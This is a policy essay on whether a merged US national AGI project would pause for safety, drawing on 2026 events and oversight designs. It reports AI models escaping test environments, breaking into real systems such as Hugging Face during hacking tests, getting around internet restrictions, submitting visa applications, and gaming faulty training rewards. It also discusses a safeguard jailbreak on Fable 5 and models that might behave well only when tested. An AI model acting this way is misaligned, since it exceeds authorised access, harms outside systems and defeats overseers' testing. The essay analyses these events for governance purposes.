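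On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. The restrictions he described go beyond the two limits in the court record. He also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war. Other parts of the government were friendlier. On 3 December Anthropic and five other companies met White House officials to discuss the administration's voluntary AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

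The dispute was about using models that already existed, so it is only indirect evidence of how the Pentagon would react to a pause in building the next one. But it shows officials rejecting a limit that a developer had justified partly on safety grounds. They could do without Claude because they had alternatives. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). After a merger, the Pentagon would have only one supplier, and it would have more reason to press that supplier because it could not switch.

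Anthropic could also refuse, explain itself in public and go to court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting it from OpenAI and Google employees, retired military officers and 149 former judges. If the same dispute happened inside a secret national project, most of these people would never hear of it. The project's director could not sue the government either, although a director might have more influence with the president than a contractor does, as Lilienthal had when Truman kept the atomic bombs out of military hands.

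### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

In June 2026 the government itself restricted access to a leading model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners who defend computer networks. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a government order to block all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect the shutdown, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

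A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government therefore caused the suspension, although it did not order Anthropic to cut off American users.

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic argues that the danger was small, because every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and the government's letter contained no details that would let outsiders judge. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its controls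 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

This is good evidence that American officials will sometimes restrain a frontier model, and quickly. In this case they were more cautious than Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners they had vetted.

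But the officials were worried about misuse by foreigners, and they allowed Anthropic to keep training models. On 26 June, four days before lifting the controls, they let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Restoring access for Americans first makes sense if the aim is to let trusted defenders repair their software before attackers get similar tools. It also gave American agencies a superior capability that foreigners lacked.

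The ban on foreign employees could also have made the models less safe, because a company that shuts some of its researchers out of its best model has fewer people to look for faults in it. A national project that required security clearances would have this problem permanently.

### Keeping software flaws secret

Intelligence agencies already face a similar choice about software. When the NSA discovers a flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it for everyone, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. Telling the manufacturer makes people safer but gives up the agency's lead.

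The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. Under rules published in November 2017, an agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies. The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do with it, and how useful it would be for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider the decision every year. The NSA acts as the board's secretariat.

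The White House has said the board usually chooses disclosure. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own internal review. That figure doesn't show how long the agency had used those flaws before disclosing them, or how dangerous the ones it kept secret were. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. It did not publish how many it was still keeping secret.

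One of the software flaws the NSA kept secret was in Microsoft Windows, and the agency built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and that some officials had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep secret. A former employee described the intelligence it produced as "unreal". The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

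Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. In May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the health service trusts in England. In June the NotPetya attack used the same tool and did about $10 billion of damage. The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

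EternalBlue closely fits the pattern of agency pressure. It produced results that its users valued, only a few people could object, and outsiders suffered most of the harm when it went wrong. But it is famous because it went wrong, and flaws that an agency reported promptly or kept without harm get less attention. The NSA may also have learned from the experience, since in January 2020 it publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft.

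The sooner outsiders are likely to discover a secret software flaw, the less an agency loses by reporting it, but the less time the agency has to use it. In a 2017 study of about 200 such flaws, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders discover roughly 6% in a year. At that rate, an agency could still use about 73% of its flaws after five years. If AI raised the rate to 50% a year, only 3% would last that long. The leaders of a national project with a short lead would face the same choice between giving up an advantage that will not last and using it while they can.

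In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed an attack it had found on new encryption standards. If a national project had found it, the NSA would probably have had a chance to argue for keeping it secret. The agency already sees some new models early because it runs the government's voluntary pre-release tests of their hacking abilities, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that, by most estimates, put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while showing their operators normal readings. It relied on four Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't know about. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

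David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Americans had first tested the worm on centrifuges like Iran's to make sure it would work. But in the summer of 2010 it spread beyond Natanz to computers around the world, and security researchers found it. According to Sanger, President Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down, then decided to continue because the worm was still doing damage and it was unclear how much the Iranians knew. He did so despite worrying that other countries might use American cyberattacks to justify their own.

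Obama's decision is a troubling precedent for AI, since officials continued to use a superior tool after it had escaped from its target. Continuing may still have been the more restrained option, because part of the purpose was to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear plants. The worm also did little harm to other computers because its makers had designed it to damage only equipment like that at Natanz, but nobody would know how to limit an escaped AGI so precisely.

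### Whether military caution covers alignment

Armed forces have strong reasons to be careful. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. A weapon that attacks its own side is worse than no weapon, and soldiers will stop trusting it. American law generally bars full production of a major weapon until it has passed tests under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, require similar tests and, for most such weapons, approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

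The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version of the language model Claude before approving it for operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models.

However, long testing does not always postpone use. The F-35 fighter received approval for full production only in March 2024. By then its manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 of the jets, and American pilots had been flying them in combat since 2018. In May 2025 Hegseth also cut about half the staff of the office that oversees such tests.

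Commanders sometimes leave a capability unused to keep it secret. By 1942 the British knew that bombers could blind German radar by dropping strips of metal foil. They held the method back for more than a year, while losing bombers almost every night, because they feared the Germans would copy it. The Germans had already discovered the same method and kept it secret for the same reason. The British first used it over Hamburg in July 1943. A national project might similarly keep its best model out of use so that China wouldn't learn what was possible, and its researchers could study the model in the meantime. But the project would probably keep training models during the delay, just as the British kept building bombers.

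Generals want an AI that obeys, so military caution overlaps with alignment where disobedience is easy to see. Michael's memo described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. But he blamed that danger on a hostile company, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. If the Pentagon had mainly feared that nobody can tell what these models' real goals are, it would have gained little by replacing Claude with three other black-box models.

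Ordinary weapons tests also depend on the weapon behaving the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of AI. If a missile guidance system works in all 1,000 realistic trials, engineers can be about 95% confident that it will fail less than 0.3% of the time in similar conditions. This works because the guidance system cannot tell a trial from a battle. A capable AI might be able to, and if it behaved well only when it thought it was being tested, a perfect score would not show how it would behave in use.

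Officials have begun to ask about the danger of AI models acting in unintended ways. According to CNA, the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to announce by the end of December how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Break-ins leave evidence that a military officer would recognise as a malfunction, but alignment researchers would sometimes have to ask for a delay without such evidence. They might want months to study a model that had passed every test and was working well in the field before letting it help build its successor.

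## How competing AI companies have used their leads

AI companies already have to decide how long to study a model before they release it or build the next one. Supporters of a merger think competition makes this time too short, so the companies' conduct is the baseline for judging a national project. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for safety several times. Most of the delays lasted weeks and affected only part of the company's work.

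### What the companies delayed in 2026

| Company and date | What it held back | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Public access to Mythos Preview | Nine weeks until the public got Fable 5, a later model with more safeguards | The model's skill at finding software flaws |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training tasks | About a month | Faults in the tasks |
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, but longer for its largest run | An attack by its own agents, and a new model's hacking ability |
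| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training and some hacking tests | Several weeks | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended | Agents that got round internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

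Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The restriction made other customers wait, but Anthropic could keep using the model itself, and the NSA began deploying Mythos within weeks. Anthropic was therefore exploiting its lead while protecting the public from misuse.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice with its other decision that April, which was to freeze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards for completing tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its staff were creating these tasks faster than they could check them, and models could earn rewards on some of them by cheating. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which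 may teach it to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

To see how much harm such faults could do, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 tasks that invited cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that a month spent checking tasks can be worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much the freeze improved ordinary models, because Anthropic chose the faulty tasks deliberately. Anthropic also suspects that faults it missed contributed to three incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models entered real computer systems without permission during hacking tests.

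After discovering the break-ins, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models, and for several weeks it stopped training them on higher-risk tasks. By 31 August most of the training had resumed.

OpenAI's summer pause followed a more serious incident. In July its models escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and four days later judged Astra safe enough to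 release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI used some of the time to expand its monitoring of models during training and testing. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This use of computing power is ongoing, and it is one of the ways Aschenbrenner suggested a project could spend its lead.

In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's previous model tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the improvement, so the delay explains at most part of it. But in late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

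### Whether the delays cost the companies their place

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fell out of the leading group after the summer pauses. In mid-September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race, ahead of OpenAI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought the other companies would struggle to catch up with either of them. However, the two had slowed down at about the same time, so their experience provides little evidence of what happens to a lab that pauses alone.

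OpenAI's September pause is a better test. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got around internet restrictions during a training run, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It has since said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but the company gave no figure.

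Anthropic's latest delay had no such trigger. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to projects such as alignment. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

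A six-week delay is a real sacrifice, because earlier in the year a different American company was taking the lead about every ten and a half weeks. It would also use up between a sixth and a third of a four-to-eight-month lead over China. The effect on Anthropic's position probably won't be clear until the delayed model's original release date.

Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence that shareholders will tolerate a short delay, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and may also have affected the price.

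### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, previously committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes safety goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable" but does not treat as hard commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It also issues a risk report every three to six months.

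Anthropic's reasoning resembles the case for a merger. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation needed. If American labs are often only weeks apart, a company that will pause only with a significant lead will rarely have to pause. Competition can therefore use up the time for safety even at a company whose leaders say they want to be careful. The policy change is some of the best evidence for this part of the merger argument.

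A merged project would have no American competitor, but its leaders could adopt the same condition with China in mind. If they counted only a lead of at least a year as significant, a project eight months ahead would not have to pause either.

Anthropic has also been more cautious than its policy requires. It announced the November delay without claiming to have a significant lead. And a company can have other reasons to drop a burdensome promise, so Anthropic may have exaggerated the role of competition when it explained its decision.

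### The calls to slow down together

Employees at the labs have asked for help with this problem. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed the employees' July letter. The company distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires governments and companies to agree on rules that others can verify.

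In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down AI development. AI's growing role in building its successors had sharply sped up progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

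He proposes three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, since it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

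Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice America's lead, but that depends on China's pace. If the lead was eight months and American progress fell a year behind schedule, China would have to slow to two-thirds of its present speed or less for the lead to survive. With a two-year delay, it would have to slow to a third. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would slow China with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and with measures against theft and distillation.

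Altman replied the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

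The governments were less receptive. According to Alberto, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Another objection, from Karpf, is that a leading company benefits if everyone slows down, since its rivals then find it harder to catch up. He does not think the industry should regulate itself. His point is a good reason to distrust a slowdown designed by the leading company, though Amodei's plan would also let outsiders check whether Anthropic was keeping its word.

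OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems and, at the first threshold, that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and will publish its own progress on it even though the figures are commercially sensitive. It complains that it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the company cites the cost of its September pause as a reason for common rules.

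Some critics think all of this is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Most of what outsiders know about these delays comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose and have reasons to present it favourably. A company that wants rules for its rivals has a reason to stress how far its own caution set it back. A company might also describe a delay as a safety measure when it needed the time anyway. Anthropic is using part of its six weeks to set up new computing systems that will protect its models better against theft, and an outsider cannot tell whether it could have started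 training in November without them.

Independent checks of companies' safety claims are rare, and they do not always support the company. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw some unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. Embedded evaluators could provide such checks more regularly if the companies let them publish their findings.

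### Whether rivals can slow down without a merger

Even with these doubts, the delays are evidence against the claim that any American lab that pauses alone will fall too far behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some time and stayed near the front. Anthropic's task freeze in April and its delay in November also show that a company can act before a public accident embarrasses it.

But the delays have been short and partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that neither company was stopping, and Anthropic kept updating its best models through the autumn. If Anthropic's summer pause lasted four weeks, and if that pause, the month-long freeze and the six-week delay had each stopped all its work, the three would total 14 weeks, or about a quarter of the shortest slowdown Amodei says he wants. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before a new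 model may help develop the next one, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. This gap between what he does and what he recommends is about what one would expect if competition limited how far a company could go alone.

No leading lab is known to have paused for six months while its rivals carried on, so nobody has tested the kind of pause for which a merger would matter most. A merged project could pause that long without being overtaken by another American lab. The merger would also move the decision from lab heads such as Amodei and Altman, who have both asked for a slower pace, to a project overseen by a president who has rejected one.

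## Who would decide to slow down and what rules could bind them

In a merged project, the president would have the last word on any slowdown. Amodei could delay Anthropic's next model without the White House's permission, but a project director who did so against the president's wishes could be fired. No president has yet had to decide whether to slow such a project, so the closest evidence is what President Trump's officials have asked of the separate companies. Many of the same people would oversee a merger if it happened before his term ends in January 2029.

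### What the Trump administration has asked of the companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee should make sure the problems they find are fixed.

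Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. None of its four layers of control sets a level of danger at which training must stop. In a merged project, the auditors would have no independent company board to report to unless the government created a substitute.

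On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump wrote that it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days from that date, until 12 February 2027, to give Trump a report on AI's risks. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* lists civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the effects of overregulation among the report's subjects. Officials expect the task force to leave risk management mainly to the industry, according to Hindustan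 Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with AI's dangers. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* takes him to mean that speed is a safeguard. The case for a merger starts from a similar idea, that a country has to get ahead before it can take the time to be careful. But Clayton did not say how far ahead would be enough, and without a figure, officials can always say the lead is still too short for them to slow down.

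CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the study of AI's risks will be led by David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who argued that "every month counts" in the race with China. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, will oversee the system through which labs warn the government about hacks and other incidents. Neither man is an obvious advocate for a pause, though a warning from Sacks might persuade Trump more than one from a longtime supporter of slowing down.

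### Limits that officials have accepted

The administration has become more willing to check models before their release. On 2 June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models. PPC Land describes the order as a reversal, 17 months after he revoked President Biden's safety rules. The blogger Alex Goryachev says the testing happens up to 30 days before public release and names Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order. The government imposed its binding restrictions on Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order.

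A review before public release would do little to slow an intelligence explosion, because a lab could already be using the model to build the next one.

Officials also want to hear about accidents sooner. In October the force's leaders told the labs that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The charter raises the possibility of a legal duty to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose duties include advising on laws that promote AI "without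 burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

Officials have accepted these limits mostly to deal with hacking, misuse and foreign access, and have not yet accepted one that would slow the training of more capable models.

The government's largest AI programme so far leaves the companies separate. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI and government data, and in his order he compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. Twenty-four technology companies attended the first official meeting and signed memorandums promising to help, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*.

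In 2024, the US-China commission proposed an AGI programme. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest priority rating. The proposal included no conditions for slowing down, so a president who adopted it unchanged would be ordering the project to win without telling it when to stop.

### What Americans tell pollsters

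Most Americans say they prefer caution. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

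Neither question mentioned giving up part of a lead over China, and Gallup's respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people who chose caution might change their minds if a president said that a pause would let China catch up. A secret project could also avoid public pressure, because voters would not know that it had reached a dangerous stage.

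### Safeguards designed for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to keep measuring how hard alignment is and to plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. In her view, the plan should include a way to use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She warns that this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy first.

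Her main safeguard is to require approval before each dangerous step. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to the project's board of experts. It would do so before and after pretraining a model, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. Each time, the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

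The standard of proof could be very high. Hastings-Woodhouse cites American nuclear regulators, who require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. If the board accepted a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe at each of the four checkpoints, the total risk for a model that passed them all would be about one in 2,500. Testing could hardly prove that the risk was this low. Even at one checkpoint, the team would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident, and the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way when nobody was testing it.

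Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would have to wait for scientific breakthroughs, which she accepts would delay AGI. Under these rules, a lack of evidence that a model is safe is enough to stop the project, so its leaders would not have to decide whether an ambiguous warning justified a pause. But an honest board might refuse permission for longer than the project's lead lasted, giving leaders who wanted to continue a strong reason to change the rules.

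She borrows most of her other safeguards from existing organisations:

| Safeguard in the project | Precedent | How the precedent works |
|---|---|---|
| Any technical employee can halt a training run | Toyota's assembly lines | Any worker who suspects a problem can stop production |
| Employees can challenge a decision anonymously through a representative | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing opinions | A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection |
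| Urgent warnings go to the president and the board at once | CRITIC, a government channel for critical intelligence | In its first year it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one |
| An expert board approves each stage | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | It can inspect nuclear weapons plants and demand answers, but the Energy Department may reject its advice |
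| A specialist auditor checks how the project manages risk | Special inspectors general | They investigate a single government programme, such as the rebuilding of Afghanistan |

To prevent sabotage by a disloyal employee, anyone who stopped a training run would need a senior colleague's approval to keep it stopped for more than about an hour.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who track China's progress from those who build the models. Builders who wanted to go faster would have a reason to exaggerate how close China was. If the project paused because of a serious danger, she would have the government tell China about it, ideally with evidence, and seek a treaty.

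### Whether a board could stop a president

Suppose Congress creates a five-member board that needs a two-thirds majority to approve a training run. Four members would have to vote in favour, so any two could block the run. The president would probably nominate the members, but the Senate would have to confirm them, and Congress could limit how many belonged to one party.

A president could try to dismiss board members who objected. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency most like the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. That year the Supreme Court also let him remove members of several other independent bodies while they challenged their dismissals. Inspectors general are also vulnerable, since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in his first week back in office.

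How Congress writes the law could matter as much as who sits on the board. If the law lets the project continue unless the board objects, a president can disable the board by leaving seats empty. If the law instead requires the board's approval to continue, an empty board would stop the project, so the president has to fill the seats with people the Senate will confirm. An approval requirement would be harder to evade, although a president with a friendly Senate could still replace cautious members with compliant ones.

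The president might also ignore the board. A court could order the project to obey the law, but someone with a security clearance would first have to reveal the violation, and someone with a legal right to sue would have to bring the case. Congress could refuse to pay for the next training run, but that might take months, and if the project already had its money, the president could veto a law that took it away.

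Physical control would work faster. Hastings-Woodhouse describes computer chips that run only with a valid licence, an idea meant mainly for export controls and treaties. Congress could require such chips in the project's own data centres and have the board issue the licences, so that the project couldn't start a large training run without one. But engineers would probably need several years to develop this technology, and people inside the project might disable it, as Bruce Blair said officers had done with the codes on Minuteman missiles.

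A board would be most useful against a president who was undecided or impatient. It would force the project to explain its case, and it would give officials who favoured caution a lawful reason to wait. A president convinced that China was about to win would probably find a way to bypass it.

### Triggers, reserved computers and reports to Congress

Triggers fixed in advance commit leaders to a decision before the pressure is at its worst. The project might promise, for example, to stop when a model could do most of its research unaided. It would then have to test its models often enough to notice the danger in time. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the rules AI companies had in 2025 for testing models as their "effective compute" grew, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. OpenAI's rule required tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase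 and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would have to test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

The people who write a trigger can usually remove it. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, and a president could just as easily cancel a trigger set by executive order. A law passed by Congress would last longer but would probably let the president waive the trigger in an emergency. A close race with China is the emergency a president would be most likely to declare, which is also when the trigger would matter most.

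Reserving some of the project's computers for alignment would be easier to check, because auditors can count hours of computer time without judging whether a model is safe. But the project might not keep such a promise if nobody outside could enforce it. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received that share.

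A law could make such a reserve binding. But a leader who wanted more capable models could claim that making them more reliable at difficult tasks was alignment work, so someone independent would still have to decide what qualified. The reserve would also shorten the project's lead. If progress were proportional to computing power, setting aside 25% of that power for a year would reduce an eight-month lead to five months.

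Only a few people outside the executive branch would learn what the project was doing from reports to Congress. For the most secret intelligence operations, a president may inform just eight leaders of Congress. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had been briefed on the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff. Members of Congress briefed on an alignment problem under similar rules might understand even less and have no expert to ask.

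The reports would be more useful if the law let independent technical staff read them. They would matter more when another party controlled Congress, as the Democrats will from January 2027. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the AI companies' recent conduct. But Congress might use what it learned to demand more speed. Senator McMahon, who oversaw the atomic programme for Congress, was one of the strongest supporters of a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb.

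### When AI does the work of the staff

Dissenting employees can restrain leaders who ignore every formal rule. A training run will not happen if enough researchers refuse to start it, and a single employee can warn Congress or the press.

Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, which may be hard to prove when experts disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The protection would also need to cover security clearances, as Oppenheimer's case showed.

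All of this weakens as AI takes over the work. Suppose a project employs 300 researchers and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing a reckless decision. The chance that at least one does so is about 95%. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, the chance falls to about 18%. Even thousands of AI workers may not make up for the loss, since copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. The chance would be lower still if the leaders kept the 20 people they trusted most.

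The project could train its models to report violations to the board and refuse to start unapproved training runs. If this worked, the models might be more dependable than frightened employees. But the board would be relying on the models' alignment to protect it from leaders who had not waited to check that alignment. A model that refuses orders could also refuse for bad reasons, and outside observers might not be able to tell the difference.

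The government might not want such a model in any case. Officials who saw Claude's refusals as a danger to military operations would probably not build an AI that could refuse the president.

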